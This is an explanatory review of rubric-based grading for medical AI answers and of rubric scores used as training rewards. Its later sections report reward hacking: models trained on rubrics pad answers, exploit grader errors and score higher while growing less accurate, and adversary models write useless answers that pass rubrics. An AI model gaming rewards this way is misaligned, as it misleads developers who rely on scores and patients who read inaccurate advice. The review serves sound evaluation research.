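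Longer rubrics don't solve the problem by themselves. The AUROC was 0.573 for HealthBench questions with the fewest criteria (two to six), 0.638 for those with about 10 to 13, and 0.597 for those with 16 or more, and these differences are within the margin of error. More criteria produce fewer ties, but many of the additional score differences favour the wrong answer. Among pairs that didn't tie, the original answer scored higher in 88% with the shortest rubrics and 68% with the longest. Paying physicians to write twice as many criteria would achieve little unless the new criteria state facts that models get wrong.

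### Removing the criteria that check facts

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows how much those stated facts matter. It used 490 questions from MedHallu, a dataset based on research abstracts that gives each question a correct answer and a false one. Unlike the planted errors, the false answers get the main point wrong, so they should be easier to detect. Farrow and colleagues compared three kinds of rubric, none written by physicians for the individual question. The first was a single list of 12 general criteria for every question. The second came from OpenRubrics, a model that writes fairly general criteria for each question, and the third from RubricHub, a system that writes about 29 detailed criteria for each question. These are the AUROC values on the 195 hardest pairs.

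| Rubric | Qwen3-14B as grader | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 general criteria | 0.397 | 0.500 | 0.641 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.513 | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| RubricHub | 0.736 | 0.767 | 0.792 |

With the general criteria, the result depended heavily on how much medicine the grader knew, and the weakest grader preferred the false answer more often than the correct one. Even that grader did well when given detailed criteria.

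About 79% of RubricHub's criteria for these questions checked a specific fact. When Farrow and colleagues removed those criteria, GPT-4.1's AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Removing four-fifths of any rubric would create ties, so the drop probably overstates how much the fact-checking criteria matter. But other evidence also suggests that they matter. Among criteria that at least one of the two answers met, those that checked facts were about twice as likely as the others to separate the correct answer from the false one.

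The detailed rubrics also had an advantage that a physician wouldn't have, because RubricHub's models had read most of the abstract from which the correct answer came and knew roughly which facts were relevant. A simple program that measured whether the abstract supported each answer did almost as well as the rubrics. The 0.792 is therefore close to a best case, and a physician who writes criteria before seeing the answer should expect a lower figure.

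### Warning the grader about known errors

Farrow and colleagues tried to catch the errors that rubrics missed by turning their 13 error descriptions into negative criteria worth −7 points each. GPT-4.1 applied them to the original and altered HealthBench answers. It marked the right criterion as met for 90.6% of answers with invented evidence, 86.4% of those with over-triage and 61.8% of those with a wrong treatment, but only 30.8% of those with wrong doses, 16.7% with wrong thresholds and 2.2% with omissions. The criteria worked worst for several of the errors that the physicians' rubrics had also missed, and the criterion for wrong doses didn't give the grader the correct dose to check against.

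The 90.6% for invented evidence is not much of a success either, because the grader, GPT-4.1, seems to have treated almost any study added to an answer as suspect. When Farrow and colleagues replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still called 29 of them fabricated, often because it treated the date as being in the future. It also called eight of ten real studies from before 2024 fabricated.

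General warnings also work only for kinds of error that someone has foreseen. Foreseeing kinds of error is easier than foreseeing every wrong number, and a test-maker could reuse the same 13 criteria for every question. But in this experiment, the criteria that are easy to reuse were too vague to detect a wrong number.

### Checking each claim by search

The other remedy does not use a list of errors. A grader splits the answer into claims, searches the web for each one, and judges whether the results support it. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. The grader picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. It did well on wrong doses, invented evidence and additional diagnoses. The test left out omissions, because the grader has nothing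 to search for when a warning is missing.

The search also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may be real mistakes by o3, since nobody had verified its answers. But with 36 claims in an answer, wrongly flagging a little over 2% of claims is enough to flag 55% of answers. That makes the method unsuitable for passing or failing whole answers, though it could still save a clinician time by pointing to the few claims worth checking. A search limited to reliable medical sources might raise fewer false alarms, but Farrow and colleagues did not try one because of the cost.

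### Reversed sentences and irrelevant additions

Rubrics are better at detecting errors when an answer is wrong throughout. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged growing shares of the sentences in answers from HealthBench and from WildBench, a test with general questions. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted some at random or added irrelevant ones. Reversing meanings lowered scores sharply, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench.

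This is compatible with the results for the planted errors. If the slope is the change in score from reversing no sentences to reversing all of them, reversing one sentence in twenty would lower a HealthBench answer's score by about two points on average. An answer with many false sentences will fail some criteria wherever those sentences are, but a single false sentence may not affect any criterion.

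Irrelevant additions had much less effect. Sharma and colleagues often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences this way before the score dropped by 25%. Filler lowers the score only if a negative criterion applies to it or if it makes the grader miss the useful part. Sharma and colleagues designed *RubricRobustness* to test any rubric benchmark, and they plan to release it.

### Correct criteria and missing ones

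HealthBench Professional shows that rubrics can miss most errors even when their criteria are correct. *Position* (2026), a paper that criticises medical AI for neglecting treatment outcomes, compared the test's 985 clinical criteria with medical guidelines. It found a supporting passage for 881 (89%) and a contradiction for only 28. A language model did most of the comparison, and after manual checks the paper gives a more cautious figure of 86% for supported criteria. On the same test, 89% of planted errors left the score unchanged. Correcting the 28 contradicted criteria would not help the rubrics detect a wrong dose of a drug they don't mention.

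Chen and colleagues regard the limits of fixed rubrics as intrinsic to the method, not as engineering faults. This is surely right for lists of specific facts, since a model can make a false claim about anything and the physician has to finish the list before seeing the answer. It is less clear for rubric grading as a whole. A general criterion such as "contains no factual errors" covers every possible mistake, provided the grader knows enough to apply it. On MedHallu's easy pairs, GPT-4.1 reached an AUROC of 0.933 with the 12 general criteria, slightly better than the 0.907 it reached with RubricHub's detailed ones. With better graders, general criteria could be a useful way to catch errors that the lists miss, but the grader would then have to supply the medical knowledge that was supposed to come from the physicians' rubrics.

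A rubric with gaps may still rank models correctly if the models that do better on the listed points also make fewer unlisted mistakes. Farrow and colleagues did not test whether counting the missed errors would change a ranking.

Rare errors would be hard to see in an average score even if the rubrics covered them. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B 58%, but A gives a dangerous dose in 3% of its answers and B in 1%. If the rubrics register one in five of these errors and deduct 20 points from the answer each time, A's additional errors lower its average score by 0.02 × 0.2 × 20, or 0.08 points. If the rubrics registered every error, the reduction would be only 0.4 points, and A would still score higher. A hospital choosing between the two would need a separate count of dangerous errors.

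Measuring which errors a rubric misses is fairly cheap. Farrow and colleagues spent $1,136 on model fees across all three tests, and their clinicians reviewed about 20 pairs each. A test-maker could afford to do the same before publication and report how often each kind of error lowers the score.

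## Rubric scores as a training signal

Companies also use rubric scores to train models, which has raised demand for rubrics far beyond what tests need. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a task, and a training program adjusts the model towards the answers that earn a higher score, or reward. This works well in mathematics and coding, where software can check the final answer or run the code. Software can't check advice about a worrying headache in the same way, but a rubric can supply the reward instead, as Chen and colleagues explain. HealthBench Professional tests models on 525 conversations, whereas a training set often has tens of thousands of tasks, each with its own rubric.

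### One training step

The invented rubric for the child who swallowed paracetamol gives 7 points for urging the parent to get help now, 5 for asking about the tablets and the child's weight, and 3 for plain language. It subtracts 8 for advising the parent to make the child vomit. The model might write four answers to the parent's question, which a grader then scores.

| What the answer does | Points | Reward | Advantage |
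|---|---|---|---|
| Urges help, asks the questions, uses plain language | 15 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| Urges help, uses plain language | 10 | 0.67 | +0.47 |
| Uses plain language only | 3 | 0.20 | −0.85 |
| Urges help, uses plain language, advises vomiting | 2 | 0.13 | −1.03 |

The advantage shows how an answer compares with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

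Here the average is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.35. The training program then changes the model slightly to make it more likely to write answers like the first two and less likely to write answers like the last two. This method is called GRPO, and the studies below all use some version of it.

Only score differences within the group affect training, so a grader that gives every answer the same undeserved points does no harm. If all four answers tie, the model learns nothing from the question. If the first answer also gave a wrong dose of the antidote, it would still have the highest advantage because no criterion covers doses, and the training step would make the wrong dose more likely in future answers. In a test, the missing criterion would only leave the error uncounted.

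### Rubrics written from reference answers

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in separate runs on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones. Both worked from a reference answer to each question, which the paper treats as a substitute for expert guidance. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria. Generating 16 answers to each medical question and judging each answer once on every criterion takes about 2.4 million verdicts.

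One question is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates 780 mEq (milliequivalents) for a full correction, then recommends about 150 to avoid overcorrecting. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula and 5 for recommending about 150 mEq. Unlike HealthBench's haemophilia rubric, it states the dose, but it takes that dose from the reference answer, so the criterion will be wrong if that answer is wrong.

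In the most successful version, GPT-4o mini read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single rating. The trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than one trained on ratings without a rubric. This gain is relative, equivalent to a rise from 24% to about 31%. GPT-4o mini also graded HealthBench, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that this grader overrates. That can't explain the 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test scored against an answer key.

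To study the experts' role, Gunjal and colleagues trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

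The paper says that even its weakest question-specific rubrics did significantly better than rating against a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. The 1.1-point difference between the last two rows is also too small to show that generated rubrics are better than the physicians'. Giving o3-mini reference answers when it wrote rubrics made a larger difference, raising the score from 32.4% to 35.9%. Experts may therefore be able to write one good answer per question and leave the criteria to a model. This would probably save time, but their work would still grow with the number of questions.

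### Training on HealthBench's own criteria

Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, used the physicians' criteria directly as a training signal. They trained Qwen3-32B on the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside the Hard subset and tested it on the 1,000 in that subset. With GPT-4.1 grading the test, the score rose from 14.7% to 44.6%. It reached 50.0% when the model also graded its own answers during training, above GPT-5's 46.2%.

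The model was tested on questions it had not seen, as is standard, but physicians from the same project had written the criteria for both training and testing, and the 34 shared criteria can appear in both. A model can learn what these criteria usually reward, such as asking for missing details or saying when to seek urgent care, and score higher on new conversations without knowing any more medicine. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) also trains on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tests on the remaining 1,000, so its results carry the same risk.

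Ye and colleagues' results show signs of this. The answers grew until they reached the length limit. Scores for completeness and context awareness rose a great deal, while communication quality fell. The study came before OpenAI's length correction, which would take 23.5 points off a Hard score if replies exceeded the 2,000 characters it allows by 3,000.

Ye and colleagues also found that 4,000 synthetic examples helped less than the physicians' data, and concluded that expert data gives better guidance. This may be true, but the test favoured the physicians' criteria because it used more criteria of the same kind. A test with criteria written by other experts would have been fairer.

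### RubricHub's 110,000 rubrics

For *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated rubrics for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. Shah and colleagues' clinicians needed 33.5 minutes per rubric. At that rate, writing that many by hand would take about 61,000 hours and cost $6 million. Medicine makes up 27.1% of the set, with over 30 criteria per question, or roughly 900,000 medical criteria in total, 18 times as many as HealthBench has.

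Models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro drafted criteria while looking at a sample answer. A second step merged the drafts, and a third compared two strong answers to find harder criteria that would separate excellent work from good work. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on high-scoring answers and then using reinforcement learning with these rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 22.8% to 69.3%, above the 67.2% reported for GPT-5. Simpler rubrics could produce most of the gain. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen3-14B scored 60.9% using rubrics that a single model wrote from simple instructions, and 66.2% using rubrics from the full procedure.

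Li and colleagues left out negative criteria because including them lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2% to 63.2%. They blame graders, which are less accurate on negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had found that removing negative criteria made no difference, and suggested that models are bad at foreseeing likely mistakes. The wording of Gunjal and colleagues' criteria may also have been at fault. In one of the two example rubrics in their paper, a negative criterion describes a fault ("does not mention the risks"), while in the other, a negative criterion describes good behaviour ("must not incorrectly assume"). Whether a grader adds or subtracts points for meeting these criteria, it will score one of them wrongly.

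### More complete and less accurate

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it is supposed to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined what a model learns from RubricHub's rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. They evaluated the answers with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which were used in training.

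Some of the hacking exploited the grader's mistakes. In the medical run with GPT-4o mini as grader, all three panel models at first rejected 39% of the credit the model had earned since the previous check. By the end they rejected 65%. The training score kept rising, but the HealthBench score peaked at 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, the panel rejected only 15% to 21% of new credit, and the HealthBench score reached 31.6%. With both graders, the most common mistake was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion.

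Even with the stronger grader, the answers got worse in ways that the rubrics did not cover. On 500 questions, the panel compared the model's answers from before and after medical training. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. Its ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

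| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the points in these rubrics reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% depend on whether it is correct or leaves something out. The answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. They met 60% of the criteria for including a safety disclaimer, up from 26%, but their safety rating fell slightly.

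The false statements probably came with the extra length. As answers met more of the criteria that reward content, they made more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was not linked to how many of these criteria an answer met. A patient who reads the longer answer still sees more errors.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not have physicians rate the answers, and they ran each training set-up only once. Their instructions for judging without rubrics may also exaggerate the decline, because judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness and mark down long lists with several errors, a description that fits the trained model's answers fairly well. But the instructions alone are unlikely to explain a fall of almost three points in conciseness.

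The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, where criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight. The trained model's score rose from 21.2% to 30.8%, while the panel's overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The model's replies also grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. With OpenAI's length correction, the score would have risen only from 20.8% to 22.2%. The correction may be too large for this model, but much of the gain could reflect longer replies.

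### Answers designed to cheat

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks for such loopholes before training on a task. One model writes a task and its rubric. An adversary model, which can see the rubric, then tries to write an answer that scores as high as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The rubric passes if the honest answer scores at least 20 percentage points higher than the adversarial one, and nearly 99% of the generated rubrics failed.

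The system can then try twice to repair a failed rubric. It keeps a new positive criterion only if the honest answer meets it and the useless one does not, and a new negative criterion only if the reverse is true. Another model uses the loopholes to rewrite the instructions for future tasks and rubrics, which is the "meta-prompt evolution" of the title.

In one task, an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat has had several falls, and the family asks about blood thinners. The adversary's answer gave the patient one point for age instead of two on a stroke-risk scale, and recommended a reduced dose of apixaban without justification. The original rubric covered neither error. After the repair, the average reward for the training model's own answers to this task fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

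Dai and colleagues also collected 12,147 cases from training in which the rubric favoured an answer that lost a comparison made without the rubric. GPT-5.5 sorted them by cause:

- In a third of the cases, the answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised. One business report treated a whole market as the firm's own revenue and still scored 68%, compared with 32% for the better report.
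- In 29%, loose wording was to blame. If a criterion asks only that an answer "mentions in some way" a topic, a passing reference can earn full points.
- In 14%, the rubric required an answer that was wrong, out of date or only one of several defensible ones.

Missing positive criteria caused at most 1% of the cases. Positive criteria can't detect content that should not be in an answer, so adding more of them often leaves the error unpenalized. Yet about four-fifths of the repairs the system accepted were positive criteria. These can still help if they state the correct value, such as two points for age. Models wrote all of these rubrics, so the percentages may not apply to experts' rubrics.

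On HealthBench Professional, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 42.4% after training on unrepaired rubrics and 53.3% with the full method, both adjusted for length. Most of the improvement came from rewriting the instructions, which alone raised the score to 50.6%. The full method's gains were concentrated in writing tasks such as referral letters, where the score rose from 19.9% to 59.0%, while scores for clinical consultation and research each rose by only half a point. During training, the adversary still found a new loophole in 247 of 293 rubrics after their first repair.

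*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a remedy that takes less work, which is to hide a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't learn one template that satisfies every criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) criticizes this method because it doesn't fix the faulty rubric. Hiding criteria also can't supply a missing one, so it would not have caught the apixaban error.

### Better answers or a better fit to the list

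One argument for generated rubrics is that models trained on them score higher on expert-written rubrics they have never seen, so even imperfect criteria must teach something useful. The best evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who trained a 27-billion-parameter model for medical tasks and tested it on the Hard subset of *PRBench*, where lawyers and finance professionals wrote the criteria. Its score rose from 18.9% to 25.5% after training on repaired rubrics, but only to 20.1% after training on unrepaired ones. Padding is unlikely to explain the gain because the training reward penalised answers over 2,000 characters.

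The gains on GPQA-Diamond also support the reply, since listing more topics doesn't help on a multiple-choice question. Gunjal and colleagues also found that one fixed list of general criteria worked less well than rubrics for each question, so the question-specific content seems to matter.

A higher score on experts' rubrics does not show that the answers are better overall. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the HealthBench score rose while the panel's rating of the replies fell. The untrained model could also meet most of the medical criteria when it saw them, scoring about 75% with the rubric in its instructions and 25% without. Some criteria reveal the fact they ask for, so the model may not have known all of these facts already. Even so, much of the gain from training may come from getting better at guessing what the rubric contains.

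Physicians could separate the two by comparing answers from before and after training, without seeing a rubric or knowing which model wrote which. Some pairs should be of similar length, so that the physicians aren't just reacting to padding. They should also count the false statements in each answer, as well as the share of claims that are false. A control model trained only to write longer, well-organised answers would show how much of the gain in rubric scores is possible without training on medical criteria.

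Paying physicians to compare the answers would be cheap compared with writing training rubrics. If two physicians each spent ten minutes per pair on 300 pairs of answers, the work would take 100 hours and cost $10,000 at $100 an hour.

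## Machine-written rubrics compared with physicians' rubrics

The rubrics that o3 wrote for clinical notes cost only $0.02 each, but similar rankings alone can't show that they measure what clinicians' rubrics measure. Several papers from 2026 try to bring generated rubrics closer to experts' rubrics, and one tests whether raising an answer's score on a generated rubric also raises its score on a physician's.

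### What a model's own criteria miss

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,147 pairs of answers for which earlier datasets recorded people's preferences. The tasks cover chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs in which a careless judge would choose the worse answer, for example because it is at least 1.5 times as long, looks tidier or sounds more confident.

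Two annotators then wrote criteria for each task independently, without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes-or-no items. Some items spell out what the task only implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people.

Models picked the better answer in each pair. Without a rubric, GPT-4o mini was right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because the worse answer was so often longer or more polished. Systems that first wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%. Zhang and colleagues report that human rubrics beat generated ones by 27%, presumably in percentage points, which would bring accuracy to about 85%. The models could evidently check good criteria but had trouble thinking of them, especially the implied ones.

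The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. The human rubrics were also cleaner than most, because a criterion was kept only if two people had thought of it. HealthBench did not require this of its physicians' criteria.

### Condensing physicians' criteria into 29

One way to save experts' time is to reuse what they have already written. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, started from the physicians' criteria for HealthBench's health data tasks, the theme on which leading models did worst. They condensed these criteria in four steps:

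1. A model converts each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. Software groups criteria whose embeddings are close together.
3. Experts review the groups, move misplaced criteria and remove outliers.
4. Each group becomes one general criterion.

For example, the group about staying faithful to the evidence includes one physician's criterion that a summary preserve the patient's details and another about invented laboratory results. The process produced 29 shared criteria. Two experts checked 500 of the group assignments, a tenth of the total, and found 95% correct, with a kappa of 0.9.

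Most of the 29 criteria don't apply to any given question, so a model rates each one's relevance on a five-point scale and keeps those with high ratings. This selection matched the human rubrics 83% of the time. During training, an answer's reward is the number of good criteria it meets minus the number of bad ones, all divided by the number selected. If the model selects eight criteria and an answer meets five good ones and one bad one, the reward is (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5.

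Models trained this way performed competitively with models trained on physicians' task-specific criteria. Yang and colleagues graded both with expert-written rubrics instead of their own 29 criteria, which avoids a circular test. They used unseen health data conversations, the Hard subset of HealthBench, and CSEDB, a Chinese medical test. CSEDB is the most informative of the three because its rubrics come from a different project and emphasise different qualities.

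The result shows that the 29 criteria are useful for training, but Yang and colleagues don't show or claim that the criteria could replace physicians' rubrics in a test. Like HealthBench's shared criteria, the 29 are too general to specify a particular patient's dose. The method reuses physicians' work for new questions, but physicians first had to write about 5,000 criteria.

### Borrowing rubrics from similar questions

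A model can also imitate physicians' rubrics without condensing them. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) describes a method in which a search program finds the 20 HealthBench questions most similar to a new question. The program puts those questions and their physicians' rubrics into the prompt, and Qwen3-14B writes a rubric for the new question.

Dhole tested this on 300 HealthBench questions for which physicians had written answers. A grader scored each answer twice, once on the physicians' rubric and once on the generated one. Spearman's correlation measured how similarly the two sets of scores ranked the answers. Like Kendall's tau, it runs from −1 to 1, but it gives more weight to large differences in position. With eight answers, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.98, while swapping the best and the worst lowers it to −0.17.

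| How the model wrote the rubric | Correlation | Average score of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.426 | −3.5% |
| 20 random examples | 0.466 | 39.7% |
| After fine-tuning on physicians' rubrics | 0.457 | 28.7% |
| 20 similar examples | 0.545 | 40.8% |
| Physicians' own rubrics | 1 | 36.6% |

The negative average in the first row is odd because physicians wrote the answers. One of Dhole's cases suggests an explanation. A woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Without examples, the model wrote five positive criteria worth 17 points and five negative ones worth −17. All five negative criteria describe good behaviour, such as avoiding a definite diagnosis without an examination. A grader that follows its instructions would deduct points for each, so a perfect answer would score zero.

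With similar examples, only one of the five negative criteria has this fault, and a perfect answer would score 47/57, or 82%. Some of RubricRAG's advantage therefore comes from learning the wording of HealthBench's criteria. But a model can also learn the wording from random examples, and those raised the correlation only to 0.466. The further rise to 0.545 probably reflects better medical content.

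In the labour example, the rubric based on similar questions is more practical, covering steps such as preparing for transport and monitoring the mother and baby. But both generated rubrics miss details of the kind that largely make specialists valuable. Neither mentions a prolapsed umbilical cord, and neither penalises telling the woman to perform manoeuvres that nobody in labour can do on herself, a mistake for which the physicians' rubric deducts 10 points.

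### Training a rubric writer

In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to write rubrics for new questions without needing examples. They first fine-tune it on about 207,000 generated rubrics, most of them from RubricHub, then improve it by reinforcement learning on questions without human rubrics or answers.

For each question, the model writes eight rubrics. A second model writes one answer to fit each rubric and then grades every answer on every rubric. A rubric earns a high reward if the answer written for it also scores well on the other seven rubrics. Here is an invented example with three rubrics.

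| Answer written for | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Rubric B | 60% | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| Rubric C | 75% | 60% | 90% | 75% |

Rubric B gets the lowest reward because it is too narrow. An answer can satisfy it completely and still leave out most of what C requires. Rubrics also get smaller rewards for distinguishing between the answers and for not repeating criteria.

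The method can combine ideas scattered across the eight rubrics, but it can't add one that is missing from all of them. If no rubric requires an answer to check for pregnancy before recommending a drug, an answer that skips the check loses no points.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on 700 questions with expert rubrics. For each question, they used the expert rubric and the generated one to rank answers from eight language models. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.457 for the largest version, which has 14 billion parameters, compared with 0.160 for the same model before training. GPT-5.2, the best of the general models, reached 0.434.

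| Subject | GenRubric-14B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine (HealthBench) | 0.320 | 0.312 |
| Finance (*PRBench*) | 0.552 | 0.526 |
| Law (*PRBench*) | 0.493 | 0.475 |
| Long reports (*ResearchRubrics*) | 0.645 | 0.579 |

GenRubric-14B matches a much larger model, but in medicine neither comes close to reproducing the physicians' ranking. GenRubric-14B's top-ranked answer was also the physicians' first choice for only 34% of the medical questions. HealthBench may be harder to predict partly because its rubrics are shorter than those in PRBench and ResearchRubrics, so one unusual criterion can change the order of the answers.

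### Refining a draft with sample answers

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, don't train a model at all. They improve a draft by seeing how it scores real answers. For each task, they collect five answers from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and three from a weak one, Llama-3.1-8B. They then calculate an "edge" for each criterion:

edge = share of strong answers that meet it − share of weak answers that meet it

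If four of the five strong answers and one of the three weak ones include a request for a child's weight, that criterion's edge is 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47. The system writes five draft rubrics and keeps the one with the highest average edge.

The next stage adds criteria in four ways. The system takes useful criteria from the rejected drafts and checks that the rubric covers everything the task asks for. It also writes a deliberately bad answer, asks a reviewer model that hasn't seen the rubric to list the defects, and adds a criterion for any defect the rubric doesn't cover. Finally, it writes an answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric and asks a reviewer what is still missing.

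The last stage removes criteria that have an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive or weak answer could meet. Adding and removing criteria can then begin again.

In four tests with expert rubrics, a single draft rubric had an average correlation of 0.359 with the experts' rankings. One round of refinement raised this to 0.408 and a second to 0.428. In the first round, the deliberately bad answers helped most. On HealthBench, the final correlation was 0.388, compared with 0.365 for the next best method, which repeatedly splits broad criteria into finer ones. Tkachenko and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on Rubricon's rubrics. Its score on physicians' rubrics rose by 20.5%, and it scored 4.5% higher than a model trained on the rival method's rubrics.

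The edge relies on the assumption that whatever the stronger model does more often is better. This is usually reasonable, but it can lead the system to delete good criteria. Suppose a criterion requires a reply under 150 words, and one of the five strong answers and two of the three weak ones meet it. Its edge is −0.47, so the system would delete it, even if a frightened parent needed a short reply. Rubrics refined this way could worsen the problem of overlong answers.

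On RubricBench, Rubricon was right on 59.8% of the pairs to which it gave clearly different scores, only half a percentage point more than a coding agent with no restrictions on how it built rubrics. This result is close to the 58% that Zhang and colleagues reported and far below the accuracy of human rubrics.

### Why the correlations are hard to compare

| Method | What physicians supply for HealthBench | Correlation | Answers ranked |
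|---|---|---|---|
| RubricRAG | Rubrics for similar questions | 0.545 | One physician's answer to each of 300 questions |
| Rubricon | An example answer to each question | 0.388 | Eight models' answers to the same question |
| GenRubric-14B | Nothing | 0.320 | Eight models' answers to the same question |

RubricRAG's figure measures whether two rubrics agree about which questions physicians answered well. The other two figures measure whether rubrics agree about which answer to a question is best, which is what a developer comparing models wants to know. Rubricon's advantage over GenRubric may come from its inputs. When Tkachenko and colleagues gave another trained rubric generator the physicians' example answers and some model answers, its correlation on HealthBench rose from 0.172 to 0.279. Rubricon also used a different set of HealthBench questions, only those with at least ten criteria.

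These figures don't show how well a second physician would have done. On the medical questions, GenRubric-14B's rubrics had a Kendall's tau of 0.26 with the physicians' rubrics. When two clinicians wrote rubrics for the same clinical notes, the median tau between them was 0.38 to 0.57, so the generated rubrics seem to be worse than a colleague's, but perhaps not by much. HealthBench can't be used to compare two physicians directly because it has only one physician-written rubric per conversation.

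### Editing an answer to pass or fail a rubric

Skalnes and colleagues study how an answer's score on a physician's rubric changes when its score on a generated rubric rises or falls. They used 105 HealthBench questions, 15 from each theme, and left out the Hard subset. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote a rubric for every question, and GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the answers.

Terra then made two edited versions of each answer, one that had to pass every criterion in a generated rubric and one that had to fail every criterion, with instructions to change as little as possible. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the edited answers on the physicians' rubric. Answers were also edited in the same way to pass or fail the physicians' rubric, then graded on the generated ones. All criteria counted equally, and a model reworded negative criteria so that passing was always good.

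The result is the share of criteria that moved, out of those that could have moved:

gain after a "pass" edit = (criteria passed after − criteria passed before) ÷ criteria failed before

loss after a "fail" edit = (criteria failed after − criteria failed before) ÷ criteria passed before

Suppose an answer passes six of a physician's ten criteria. After an edit to pass a generated rubric, it passes two criteria that it had failed but fails one that it had passed, for a total of seven. The gain is divided by the four criteria the original answer failed, so it is (7 − 6)/4, or 25%. If an edit to fail the generated rubric instead leaves the answer passing only two criteria, the loss is divided by the six that the original passed, so it is (6 − 2)/6, or 67%. Skalnes and colleagues add up the criteria across all questions before dividing.

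| Edit | Graded on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a generated rubric | Physicians' rubric | 11% gain with Opus 5's rubrics, no significant gain with the other two |
| Pass the physicians' rubric | Generated rubrics | Significant gain only on Qwen's |
| Fail a generated rubric | Physicians' rubric | 55–70% loss |
| Fail the physicians' rubric | Generated rubrics | 40–65% loss |

If Terra's answers initially passed two-thirds of the physicians' criteria, as GPT-5's did in the same study, the 11% gain would raise the average score by less than four points, while the losses would lower it by 37 to 47 points.

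The asymmetry probably arises because good answers already contain the points that everyone would list. Nearly any rubric for chest pain will include advice to seek emergency care, so removing that advice from an answer lowers its score on nearly all of them. The criteria that a good answer still fails depend more on who wrote the rubric. Skalnes and colleagues had a model rate how closely each generated criterion resembled the nearest physicians' criterion, on a scale from 0 to 9. The average was about 4.5 for criteria the answers passed and 3.5 for those they failed.

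### Different amounts of editing

Editing an answer to pass a generated rubric took about 78 words of additions and deletions, while editing one to fail took 339 and cut the average answer to 42% of its original length. An answer that has lost more than half its text will fail many criteria on any rubric, whether or not the generated and physicians' rubrics have much in common. Skalnes and colleagues could have measured this effect by randomly cutting the original answers to the same length and grading those too.

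They also edited answers for one criterion at a time, which changed much less text. When they edited an answer to pass a generated criterion it had failed, its results on all the physicians' criteria stayed the same in 82% to 87% of cases. When they edited an answer to fail a generated criterion it had passed, those results all stayed the same in only 47% to 57% of cases. These "fail" edits shortened answers by just 8%, so lost text is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But they changed about twice as many words as the "pass" edits, which may explain part of it.

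The pattern held when most other models wrote and edited the answers, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20. With 105 questions, some small gains may have gone undetected.
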